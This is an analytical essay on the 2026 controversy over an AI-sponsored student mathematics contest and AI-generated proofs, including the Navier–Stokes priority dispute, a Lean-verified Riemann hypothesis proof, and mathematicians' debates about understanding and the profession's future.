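The pair posted their finished result, a forced Euler blow-up, on September 7, the day before OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI recognized their priority. They believed they also had a blow-up for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker viscosity, but they did not have the full theorem, which OpenAI reached first.

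Whether OpenAI broke the custom depends on what it knew. By its own account, it started because it had heard that others had succeeded, which is the kind of knowledge the American guidelines call valuable. It disclosed the rumor, as it should have. But on September 3, two days before the agents finished, Buckmaster emailed someone at the company that a paper was coming. A mathematician who cared about the custom might have paused the work until after talking with Buckmaster. Buckmaster made that harder by not naming the problem and by putting off a conversation until the following week, though both were reasonable for someone who feared competition.

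Buckmaster says outside pressure made the pair publish before they had turned the AI-written proofs into readable papers. He apologized for the papers' quality and called the Euler paper AI slop. The critics feared that a student contest would push people to publish in this way, but here two experienced researchers did so because a company was about to announce a bigger result.

OpenAI has a better defense against the complaint about peer review. Mathematicians routinely announce results before a journal has accepted them. The company released its Navier–Stokes proof and a Lean version with the announcement, and had done the same for the ten results in August. That satisfies the European code, which calls for full details but not a referee's approval. It falls short of the Leiden Declaration, whose drafters insisted that press releases can't replace peer-reviewed publication, but many universities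 also fall short of it when they publicize new preprints.

Leaving others to check the results without pay isn't misconduct under any of these standards either. The critics' complaint about this unpaid work was reasonable, but calling the practice misconduct made the complaint easier to dismiss.

### From OpenAI to "AI companies"

Although the critics accused "AI companies" in general, nearly all of the evidence concerns OpenAI. Miller and Fournier-Facio discussed OpenAI's papers, and the Yang–Mills committee was examining an OpenAI proof. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, one of the two people complaining was an Anthropic employee.

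Anthropic is most open to criticism for hasty announcements. Alpöge announced the six-sphere result in August without independent confirmation, a weaker basis for a public claim than OpenAI had for its Navier–Stokes proof. But Alpöge supplied the full argument for others to examine, and a hurried manuscript is not fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

It is also unclear how far Anthropic is responsible for Alpöge's actions. Buckmaster describes his work with Alpöge as purely personal, while Bubeck says the pair admitted using Anthropic's internal models for the Euler proof and that Alpöge's posts made it look partly like a company project. Access to unreleased models is a substantial contribution from an employer, even without a formal agreement. Providing that access would make Anthropic partly responsible for how the pair presented their results, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic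 used anyone's ideas without credit.

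## Corporate sponsorship and the interests of students

The Mathathon's critics thought the sponsors would gain publicity and influence over mathematics in return for a million dollars in AI credits, while the participants risked their reputations. They also objected to giving each team $20,000 in credits, more than most mathematicians could ever spend on a single result. These objections would apply even if no company had committed research misconduct, such as failing to credit earlier work.

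### Publicity and leverage

The critics' argument about publicity depends on the premises that AI companies use research mathematics as advertising and that the contest would give them successes to advertise. Two further premises are needed for their argument about leverage, that a company gains power over mathematicians by paying for their work and that the company's goals may differ from theirs.

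The premises about publicity are easy to accept. CalMatters (2026) reported that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had pledged to support AI education in American schools. Many of the pledges were connected to a government AI contest for students, and CalMatters quoted a description of the support as "for sure a marketing move". Events that bring mathematicians and AI developers together can also generate hype unintentionally. *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* (2025) describes two invitation-only meetings meant to encourage frank conversation. Hyperbolic quotes from the press coverage still spread on social media, without the considered opinions of mathematicians.

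Publicity for a sponsor also benefits the students if the company advertises a correct proof and names the team that found it. The critics feared that companies would instead "take credit for the effort of talented undergrads". The organizers could have reduced that risk by forbidding sponsors to announce a result before the team had posted its proof.

A sponsor's leverage depends on how badly the recipient needs the money. The organizers said their sponsors had no say in their decisions, and OpenAI's exit partly tested that independence. The organizers lost perhaps half of their credits in a day, but the contest later gained a new partner, SAIR. A student club that loses a sponsor can also shrink a weekend event or move it online. Mathematicians seem to have had more influence over OpenAI that week than OpenAI had over the contest.

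However, a sponsor can have influence without making any decisions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of problems for testing AI models. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the group needed OpenAI's permission to disclose its involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but disclosed the partnership only around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model. Even then, it did not explain who owned the problems or what access OpenAI had to them.

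The Mathathon's organizers could have supported their claim of independence by publishing their agreements with the sponsors. Readers could then have checked whether a company was allowed to use the teams' names in advertising or keep their conversations with its models. A hundred teams correcting a model's mathematics for 40 hours would produce valuable training data that might be worth more to a company than the publicity.

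Mathematicians have long accepted money from outsiders. After the Second World War, the US Navy funded much pure mathematics through its Office of Naval Research. Claude Shannon founded information theory while working at a telephone company's laboratory, and a businessman's fortune funds the $1 million prize for the Navier–Stokes problem. DARPA, a military agency, was one of the Mathathon's supporters. This history is good evidence that such money does not always corrupt research.

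The precedent of earlier corporate funding is a weaker answer to the critics, because AI companies have more to gain from how a theorem is credited. The telephone company sold telephone service and had little to gain if the public misunderstood how a theorem was proved. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models that help prove the theorems, so they have a reason to exaggerate the models' part and play down the students'.

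Sponsors also gain leverage when other funding disappears. CalMatters reported that the federal government was cutting funding for science and mathematics education while relying on private partners to fill the gap. A department that needs a company's money to pay its doctoral students depends on that company much more than a club planning a weekend event does.

OpenAI's later giving is therefore a more serious test of the critics' concern. *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (Euronews, October 16, 2026) reported a pledge about five times OpenAI's likely share of the Mathathon credits. If the foundation plans several years of work around that money, it will have more reason than the students had to avoid offending OpenAI.

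### Where the harm to reputations would come from

The critics argued that mathematicians haven't agreed on how to judge AI-generated results or deal with AI companies, so a student who entered an event closely associated with two of those companies might later face disapproval, perhaps from a hiring committee. They concluded that the organizers had failed to care for young mathematicians and that the event exploited them.

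An obvious reply is that university students are adults who can decide for themselves which contests to enter. In *Free Inquiry in Mathematics*, Thomas Sinclair (2026), a mathematician at Purdue University, writes about inquiry in general and defends the freedom to play with a question, including by asking a machine, without "the leave of a mandarin class of caretakers". By his argument, students have a right to put a conjecture to an AI model, but that right can't protect them from what their colleagues will think of them.

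A free choice should also be an informed one. On September 1, the front page of the contest's website did not mention reputations. Anyone who read the open letter knew about the reputational risk, so the critics helped students make an informed choice, but their criticism also made entering riskier.

Some of the possible harm would have come from the event itself. A team that announced a false proof, or could not explain its own argument to the examiners, would have damaged its members' reputations even if mathematicians had been enthusiastic about AI. The 40-hour limit made such failures more likely.

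The rest of the danger depends on disapproval, since a hiring committee would not hold participation against an applicant if its members thought the contest harmless. The 771 people who called the Mathathon a "harmful enterprise" included professors who advise and hire young mathematicians. Their criticism gave students a good reason to expect disapproval, so the critics were partly creating the danger they warned about.

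The mathematicians' warning could still be sincere and accurate. They may have known that colleagues already disapproved, and they invited sympathy for participants by describing them as talented and exploited. But they could have lowered the risk by promising not to hold participation against anyone. They also showed no similar concern for the organizers, many of whom were undergraduates too and were more closely identified with the event than any contestant would have been.

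The pressure increased in October, when the Association for Human Mathematics called OpenAI's release of more than 700 files "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company (*Statements*, 2026). If many mathematicians come to share that view, mentioning OpenAI on a CV could hurt a student more than it would have in September.

Many other mathematicians don't disapprove. In a guide for students, Etingof (2026), a mathematician at MIT, described attitudes to AI that range from boycotts to jubilation. Timothy Gowers publicly explained why he had not signed the Fields medallists' declaration. On the day OpenAI left the Mathathon, Baker (2026) called AI "a fantastic tool" in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* and described using it to prove new theorems. But Baker added the words "at this stage in my career", and students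 may not be able to admit to using AI as freely as an established mathematician can.

The same problem limits the comparison with Epoch AI's 2025 symposium. Ken Ono, one of the 30 mathematicians who took part, told Scientific American that he had watched an AI model take ten minutes to solve what he considered a good PhD-level problem. He evidently didn't mind being publicly associated with the event, but he was already a well-known number theorist.

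The timing of students' applications also matters. An undergraduate who entered in 2026 might apply to graduate school within a year or two but would probably not seek a permanent academic job until the 2030s, when attitudes may be quite different. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) proposes that hiring committees rely less on papers alone and more on talks, discussion and oral examination. If committees do so, having defended a result in front of mathematicians would be useful preparation.

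### The survey of graduate students and postdocs

Few of the people arguing about young mathematicians had asked many of them for their views. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) did so through an anonymous online questionnaire, reported in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. The three MIT graduate students first surveyed their own department, then opened the wider survey on September 17, a week after OpenAI left the Mathathon, and closed it on October 8. Colleagues forwarded it to department mailing lists, and it also spread through group chats and word of mouth.

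The survey received 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85% of respondents were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. Almost all answered before OpenAI's large release of October 6.

Respondents were asked whether they had become more or less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Of the 266 who answered, 186 (69.9%) said less likely. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3% expected AI to make it harder to get an academic post. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that more than three-quarters felt less motivated to do research.

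The 70% includes everyone whose chance of staying fell, whether from 90% to 85% or all the way to 10%, so it doesn't show how many plan to leave. The question didn't mention AI, so some respondents may have been thinking about funding or their own research, although AI is the most likely reason given the survey's subject. Worried people may also have been more willing to fill in the form.

Brandenberger and colleagues describe their survey as an informal "temperature check", not rigorous data collection, but Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, treats the answers as signs of a dying field. That goes much too far, because finding out whether mathematics is losing its young researchers would require following them for several years and comparing their departures with those of earlier groups.

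The survey found that many people at the start of a mathematical career felt insecure that September, so it was reasonable for the Mathathon's critics to ask how a prominent AI contest would affect them. But the survey can't show that the contest or its sponsorship would have made things worse, because it had no questions about either and left out undergraduates, the group the critics were most worried about. The organizers could also cite the loss of motivation in their own favor, since they had said they wanted to keep young people enthusiastic and hopeful.

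Respondents' written comments suggest that the argument about reputation is one-sided, because a young mathematician could lose standing by using AI, by avoiding it, or just by being suspected of using it. One respondent who found AI useless feared for their reputation because people now assume that everyone uses it. Another looked forward to using it openly with colleagues instead of "shamefully" and alone. A third had an adviser who expected heavy use. Brandenberger and colleagues published a random half of the comments, which shows that such worries exist but not how common they are.

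Some respondents were also tired of others defending them. One complained that tenured professors' declarations about mathematical understanding did nothing to ease the next generation's anxiety. This complaint is less fair to the Mathathon letter, because its first four signatories were PhD students.

### The price of a result

The critics wrote that there is "no reasonable future model" in which every research mathematician receives $20,000 in credits to prove a result. This counts against the contest only if a contest should not promote a way of working that most mathematicians can't afford.

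The figure of $20,000 per result is only a rough guide, because $20,000 was a team's budget for the whole weekend, and a team might have produced several results or none.

A science can depend on expensive equipment and still be fair if researchers share it, as astronomers do when they apply for time on large telescopes. But mathematics has been unusually cheap, and a gifted student at a poor university could compete with little more than a library and time to think. The critics were right to see the loss of that equality as harmful.

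Students were already paying for AI access before the Mathathon had awarded any prizes. Of the 181 survey respondents who said how they paid for AI subscriptions, 62% paid at least partly themselves. Universities or departments helped 23% pay, advisers or research groups helped 20%, and AI companies gave 12% free access. DeepTech reports that about 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month for the top ChatGPT plan. A team's $20,000 would have covered one subscription to that plan for more than eight years.

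The contest would therefore have given some students access they could not otherwise afford, which is the best reply to the critics' argument. Canceling it would not have given anyone else more access. But the benefit would have been narrow and brief. The organizers wanted "the top math talent worldwide", and such applicants are more likely than most to study at universities that can pay for AI tools. After the weekend, most of them would have had to pay for access, so the free credits would also have served as a product sample.

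The companies could have spread the same support more widely. At list prices, $2 million buys the $200-a-month plan for about 830 people for a year. That would have done more for equality than supporting a hundred teams for a weekend, though it would also have tied more young mathematicians to one company's product.

Brandenberger and colleagues found that unequal access to computing power was among the concerns most widely shared by respondents with different opinions of AI. One respondent feared that the job market would become a "big class struggle" between people who could afford the strongest models and people who couldn't if hiring criteria stayed the same. Another compared a professor's $2,000 of tokens with a $40,000-a-year postdoc grant and expected administrators to choose the tokens. These fears are about hiring and funding, which a contest can do little to change, so they support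 the critics' worry about inequality much better than the critics' demand to cancel the Mathathon.

### Changing the contest

The organizers could have dealt with some of these objections by changing the event, but the changes solve different problems.

A neutral host would have helped most with leverage and reputation. First Proof is a working example. Harvard's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* reports that the organizers, who included the Harvard professor Lauren Williams, invited both the public and AI companies to try the problems. A student who entered would have joined a project run by mathematicians. A neutral host doesn't prevent advertising, though, since OpenAI still publicized its answers.

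Smaller credits would have addressed the complaint about cost. With $200 per team, the students would have had a budget that some graduate students already spend every month. The companies would have gained at least as much publicity, because a famous conjecture solved for $200 makes a better advertisement than one solved for $20,000.

A longer contest would have given students more time to understand their results and avoid embarrassing mistakes, but it would not have changed who paid. A team with $20,000 for 40 hours can spend $500 an hour. Over a full week, the same budget allows about $120 an hour, and spending at the original rate would cost $84,000 per team. Without more money, a longer event would have required teams to use the models less intensively.

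The critics complained that the companies would care only about whether Claude or ChatGPT proved "the most flashy result". OpenAI's withdrawal removed that rivalry from the event, but the students also lost the freedom to offend one large donor and still have another.

The most defensible version would have had a neutral host that controlled a modest budget and could spend it on any company's models. The budget could have come from a public program such as DARPA's expMath. Companies could still have advertised the results, and some mathematicians would have objected to military funding instead.

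### The Caltech–AIM platform

The AI platform that Caltech and the American Institute of Mathematics (AIM) announced on October 7 avoids more of these objections than any version of the contest. The two academic institutions built it, so they presumably control what it does, and they describe it as made "with mathematicians for mathematicians". The people who worked on it probably include Sergei Gukov and two Caltech professors who work on machine learning, Pietro Perona and Yisong Yue, since Caltech filed the announcement's picture under those three surnames.

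It is less clear who pays for the platform. AIM's history shows that private money need not prevent a mathematical institute from serving mathematicians. It began in 1994 with support from John Fry, a founder of an electronics chain, and later won federal funding. But each use of an AI model costs money. If the platform relies on Claude or ChatGPT, an AI company could still influence it by raising prices, withdrawing a model or attaching conditions to donated access.

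Mathematicians can organize and synthesize work without racing to settle a famous conjecture. Students can use a tool for this without entering a public event under a company's name, so the risk to their reputations is much smaller. A shared platform could also make access more equal, provided that mathematicians outside Caltech and AIM can afford to use it.

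## Whether AI solves conjectures faster, and what mathematicians are for

The Mathathon's organizers asked on the event's website what the role of a mathematician is "when AI can solve conjectures faster". The critics replied in the *Open Letter about the Mathathon* that the claim behind this question "appears both motivated and empirically dubious". They also doubted that anyone could understand a research problem in forty hours. Within weeks, events made their objection about speed outdated, but their doubts about understanding remain much more credible.

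The critics presumably used "motivated" to mean that the claim suits companies that sell AI models. It does, but it can still be true. The organizers were also more cautious than the critics implied. They assumed only that AI solves conjectures faster, and left open how much it speeds up the whole path to a peer-reviewed paper.

### The evidence in early September

OpenAI's model disproved the unit-distance conjecture in May. Scientific American reported that in August the company released ten more results, each of which settled or advanced what OpenAI called a "long-standing open problem". OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof on September 8, the day before the letter came out. In February, Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* had quoted Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who expected AI's greatest impact on mathematics in 2026 to come through mathematicians' everyday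 work, not "by solving big open problems". His forecast seemed sound at the time, since the publicly available models that the First Proof team tested had correctly proved only two of its ten lemmas.

This was strong evidence that AI could settle some famous conjectures sooner than people would have. The evidence about conjectures in general was weaker, because OpenAI had not said how many problems its models had failed to solve. Open problems are also a biased sample, because they exclude conjectures that people settled within a few months, before a company's model tried them.

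The critics could have made this narrower objection, but they doubted the whole claim, and that doubt fits badly with the rest of their letter. They feared that mathematicians working on the same problems as the Mathathon teams would have to abandon their projects, which would happen only if the teams finished first. They also complained that AI companies were announcing new results every week and harming people who were "concurrently proving the same results". This second complaint weakens the possible reply that a hundred teams would finish first on a few problems even if AI is usually slower.

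### The results of October and November

On October 6, four weeks after the letter, OpenAI released its manuscripts on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, which still left hundreds of results. Quanta Magazine reported that almost all of the results came from a simple prompt to a model.

One of them was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. Many optimization problems are too hard to solve exactly, so computer scientists use fast algorithms that guarantee an answer within some factor of the best one. One such problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The standard algorithm guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a huge class of problems with no known fast method.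 Scott Aaronson reported in his blog post "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that OpenAI had supplied a Lean version of the proof. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

The blog Proofs and Prompts collected mathematicians' reactions over the next few days. Xiaolei Wu read the group theory section of the release and found almost all of the field's major open problems there. Wu had expected this to happen, but perhaps a year later. Tim Santens singled out the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which Santens had thought was "complete science fiction".

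The full Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. It concerns the zeta function, which is the sum

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\cdots$$

when the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, and which a standard method extends to other complex numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the zeros of this function, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part exactly $\tfrac12$. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains, this gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. In symbols, if $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$, the hypothesis is equivalent to

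$$\left|\pi(x)-\int_2^x\frac{dt}{\log t}\right|\le C\sqrt{x}\,\log x$$

for some constant $C$. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is weaker. It puts the real parts of all the zeros below some fixed number less than 1, which gives a larger error term.

Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof with Claude and released it only as Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that its theorem exactly matched the statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had already written in Mathlib, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland, who in February had expected little from AI on big problems, compiled the code independently and called the result "an historic moment" (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis,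 checked in Lean*).

The critics were therefore wrong to call the claim about speed empirically dubious, at least for well-known problems that can be stated precisely. In under two months, AI produced solutions to hundreds of such problems, including one that had been open for 167 years. A company that runs its strongest models on a list of conjectures can now expect to settle many of them sooner than people would.

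### What "faster" leaves out

AI has not yet solved some problems. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form $y^2=x^3+ax+b$, and its rank measures how many independent solutions in fractions it has. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. But the searches used a technique that Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006, and nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Quanta Magazine treated the race for the record as an example of AI's current limits. In October, Wu was relieved that at least the Whitehead conjecture, an old problem in topology, was still unsolved.

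OpenAI's success rate is also unknown. Henry Wilton of Cambridge, who signed the Mathathon letter, complained in Proofs and Prompts' collection that the company had not disclosed how it chose the problems or how often it failed. If it tried 500 problems to solve 372, its success rate was 74%, but if it tried 5,000, the rate was about 7%. Either would be remarkable for problems this hard, but a mathematician deciding whether to pay for a model would want to know which it was.

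AI's advantage shrinks when measured in labor instead of elapsed time. If all of the roughly 10,000 agents behind the Navier–Stokes proof had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about a century of round-the-clock work by a single agent. The real figure is lower, because OpenAI added most of the agents along the way. Most mathematicians can't afford to run that many agents. Wu had tried many times to settle one of the October problems with ChatGPT, and supposed the attempts failed for lack of the newest model or enough tokens. The Mathathon teams, with $20,000 each and whatever models the sponsors gave them, would have had resources somewhere between Wu's and OpenAI's.

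The amount of human work behind a proof also varies. Most of the October results needed only a short prompt, although the models built on earlier papers by people. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge worked with Claude for months, and Quanta Magazine reports that his expertise played a major role in repeated attempts to get closer. Towards the end, he says, Claude "began to leave me in awe". His result is better evidence that a strong number theorist with AI can beat number theorists without it than that AI alone can beat them.

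AI can also help people find errors faster. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that also claimed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, according to Torres. Human referees would probably have needed weeks to read it.

### Whether forty hours is enough

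The critics wrote that a team can't "deeply understand, solve, and communicate a problem" in 40 hours. If a model solves the problem in five hours, the team has 35 left to understand the solution and communicate it. The complaint therefore applied more strongly to a contest without AI than to one with it, as long as the proof is short enough to learn in a weekend.

Experts can build on some proofs quickly. Francesco Fournier-Facio could build on OpenAI's non-sofic group within a day because he was already an expert in the area and the central idea was easy to isolate. A team of good students from another field would have needed longer.

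At the other extreme, Alpöge had Claude write out versions of the Riemann proof for human readers, but they came to more than 250,000 pages and he did not release them. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide to the proof, begun with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The first version, dated November 21, had 164 pages. The second came a day later and had 265. This version reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements in classical language, but does not fully prove any of them.

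After about forty hours, a mathematician using three AI models had a rough outline of the argument. This would have taken anyone much longer without AI, but the outline was far from complete, which supports the critics. A shorter version of the Lean proof appeared on November 25, and Alpöge expects people to simplify the argument massively. Torres reports that Aaronson still expects distilling its ideas to take years.

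### The Fields medallists' declaration

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best known prize in mathematics, centered their own statement of September 11 on understanding. They had discussed it among themselves for about a week. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) regretted that they had no time to consult more widely, as the drafters of the Leiden Declaration had, but thought the situation too urgent to wait. The medalists invited others to sign, and more than 7,200 people had done so by September 16.

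Their argument starts with the role of famous problems, which mathematicians have used as landmarks to measure how well they understand a subject. A solution used to be a sure sign of new ideas, because nobody could find one without them. Other mathematicians then studied and simplified the solution over years of talks and discussions, until it was clear enough for a textbook. Some of the ideas eventually became standard tools.

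The medallists described solving a problem as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. An AI model can produce a solution without anyone gaining the understanding that used to come with it. The medallists concluded that a company that treats open problems as a benchmark pursues the proxy at the expense of understanding, and that producing true-or-false answers ever faster "could destroy fertile ground". They added that AI-generated ideas would never become "fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them and connect them to the rest of the subject. Advisers also give students problems to train them, and a student learns little from a problem that a model has solved.

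The medallists said AI could enhance genuine mathematical study, and they did not mention the Mathathon. But Peter Scholze signed both texts, and had told Universiteit Leiden in June that "the goal of mathematical research is human understanding". Terence Tao's signature was more surprising, because he had long been optimistic about AI and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. Howlett reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao now called the video "that infamous advertisement" and thought the companies were racing to build autonomous AI regardless of its value to society.

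One part of this argument was confirmed in November, when Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete proof before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Solving the most famous problem in the field was no longer a sign that the solver fully understood the solution. The prediction about fertile ground is harder to assess. Specialists took up the non-sofic group at once and soon found new examples, so at least one AI proof gave people more to do. But while a small field can absorb one such theorem in a month, it may not cope when a company settles nearly all of the field's major problems in a night.

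### Gowers's reasons for not signing

Timothy Gowers agreed with much of the declaration. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), he illustrates its point about learning with a story from when he was about eleven and tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes. He wrote down the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 and took the differences between neighbors, which are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences of those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are always 6. He found that repeatedly taking differences of $n$th powers also leads to a constant, $n!$, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. He never got from there to Fermat's theorem, but he understood difference sequences much better when he later met them in class.

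Gowers's main reason for not signing was the sentence about tools and proxies. His essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, written about 25 years earlier, describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so, to those who mainly want to understand and solve problems for that purpose. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both. He feared the declaration would imply that a large share of mathematicians, including him, had the wrong temperament.

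Gowers also worried that the profession might split into bitter camps, and insisted that he was not joining one. He agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but offered a slightly different analysis of it. He disclosed that OpenAI gives him early access to some models and free access to others, but has never paid him. He had also lost something to AI, because LLMs had removed one of the main reasons for his Cambridge research group's work, which was to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really* reports that he withheld his support from the Leiden Declaration because he objected to reserving authorship for humans, and would leave it open to a sufficiently autonomous AI.

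His objection describes mathematicians well, but it makes AI's effect on many of them look worse. Those who mainly want to understand can still learn from a proof that a model found, but those who mainly want to solve problems lose what drew them to mathematics. Nicholas Williams wrote in Proofs and Prompts' collection in October that it felt like the end of an era, and that this was sad "for those of us who like to solve problems".

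The spectrum is also relevant to the letter's claim that hurried AI-generated mathematics adds no value. A mathematician who has wanted to know for twenty years whether a conjecture is true might disagree, because they would value the answer even before reading the proof.

### Nguyen's argument that understanding changes

In Proofs and Prompts' pair of responses to the declaration, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding, and even as a proof, has changed with each new tool, from geometric construction through symbolic calculation and numerical algorithms to computer-assisted proofs. He expects AI to be the next step.

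Nguyen also points out that mathematicians routinely cite theorems whose proofs they don't fully understand, and that they can use a verified machine proof the same way. The Riemann proof supports his point. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, but it was guaranteed to be correct only if a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis held. Alpöge's Lean code proves a strong enough form, so the test is now known to be reliable, and people can use it without reading the code's 17 million lines.

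He then argues that understanding is "in some sense, a luxury", because a mathematical truth can be useful whether or not anyone understands why it is true. He gives the example of finding a ship's longitude, which was once a great scientific challenge with large rewards. Satellites now do it for people with no expertise, and nobody feels sorry for them. If famous problems turn out to be easy for a machine with enough computing power, he would count that as a discovery too.

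The comparison works for people who just need an answer, such as a sailor who uses a satellite receiver to find the ship's position. But Nguyen began by agreeing that mathematicians want understanding, and a certificate that a theorem is true doesn't give them that. His argument is stronger when he says that understanding has always been selective. Mathematicians could use most AI proofs without studying them, and study only those that look likely to contain new ideas. They would still need enough trained people to judge which ones to study.

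The day after the declaration, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) recalled in *The Mathematicians are struggling* going to a university library for one book and finding a better one on the shelf beside it. Online search ended that experience for most people. Gowers's difference sequences were a find of this kind, and children can still make such finds, because an AI proof doesn't stop anyone from attempting the problem. But it does take away the chance of being first, which keeps many adults working on a hard problem for years.

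M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, wrote the other response in the pair. Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but finds it naive to be surprised that corporations have commercial goals. Universities and journals spent decades rewarding people for producing papers, so Doğan finds it strange to blame machines for becoming efficient at it. The medallists had the standing to demand a change in those rewards, and Doğan thinks they wasted the chance. Doğan also asks why anyone should assume that AI will get extremely good at proving theorems but not at understanding them. So far AI's explanations have lagged well behind its proofs, as the 250,000 unreleased pages on the Riemann hypothesis suggest. If that gap closes, a profession that relies on it for its future could be in trouble.

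### What is left for mathematicians to do

Roman Sauer, who had signed the Mathathon letter a month earlier, drew the same lesson from the October release. He described a trick he had used several times: replacing a manifold (a curved space of any dimension) with a more flexible object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work. OpenAI's model drew on both papers to solve two problems that, Sauer wrote, "could not be farther apart".

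Mathematicians might have hoped to keep for themselves the kind of insight that carries a method into a distant field. Sauer, who was "stunned", wanted them to "radically expand" their view of what a mathematician is and does. He concluded that retreating to whatever still looks human would give them a shrinking role. His reaction undercuts the doubts raised in the letter about AI's ability, but he did not withdraw his signature or defend the contest.

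By contrast, Wilton, who also signed the letter, described open problems as a resource that mathematicians had built up over decades or centuries, which gives them long-term goals and a measure of progress. On this view, OpenAI used up a large part of that shared resource in one day, and he thought that someone who wanted to destroy the mathematical community could hardly do better. A problem becomes a landmark only after many people have tried and failed to solve it. New theorems suggest new problems, and Williams noted that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures are, but if models solve new conjectures within days, few will last long enough to become landmarks.

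These reactions came from people who chose to write within days of a shock, so they can't show what most mathematicians thought. They do share a practical concern about who will enter the profession. Henry Bradford worried that bright young people may no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft, and wanted the profession to agree on a realistic path for them. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, who also signed the Mathathon letter, urged professors to read an anonymous PhD student's post on the subject, saying many students think the same way (Proofs and Prompts, 2026, *A Response to “Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?”*).

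Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, has the most specific proposal. Sanderson (2026) argues in *If math is more than proof* that if a proof no longer shows that its author understands something, mathematicians need another proxy for understanding. He suggests "motivated explanations", and wants universities to give a new and compelling one the kind of credit they used to give for solving an open problem. This would address Doğan's complaint about rewards and recognize work that the medallists consider essential. However, explanations would be harder to judge than proofs, because experts can usually agree on whether a proof is correct and may disagree about whether an explanation is illuminating. An author could also have a model write the explanation.

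Explaining is also closer to the role Thomas Sinclair of Purdue has in mind. Sinclair writes that society needs mathematicians as experts, mentors and guides, but that their knowledge gives them "no title to the territory". Mathematicians can still be useful as guides when a machine has proved a result first, provided that other people want to understand it.

The Mathathon's organizers had designed the oral defense to reward explanation too. A student who had only prompted a model could have presented a correct proof there and still not won a prize.
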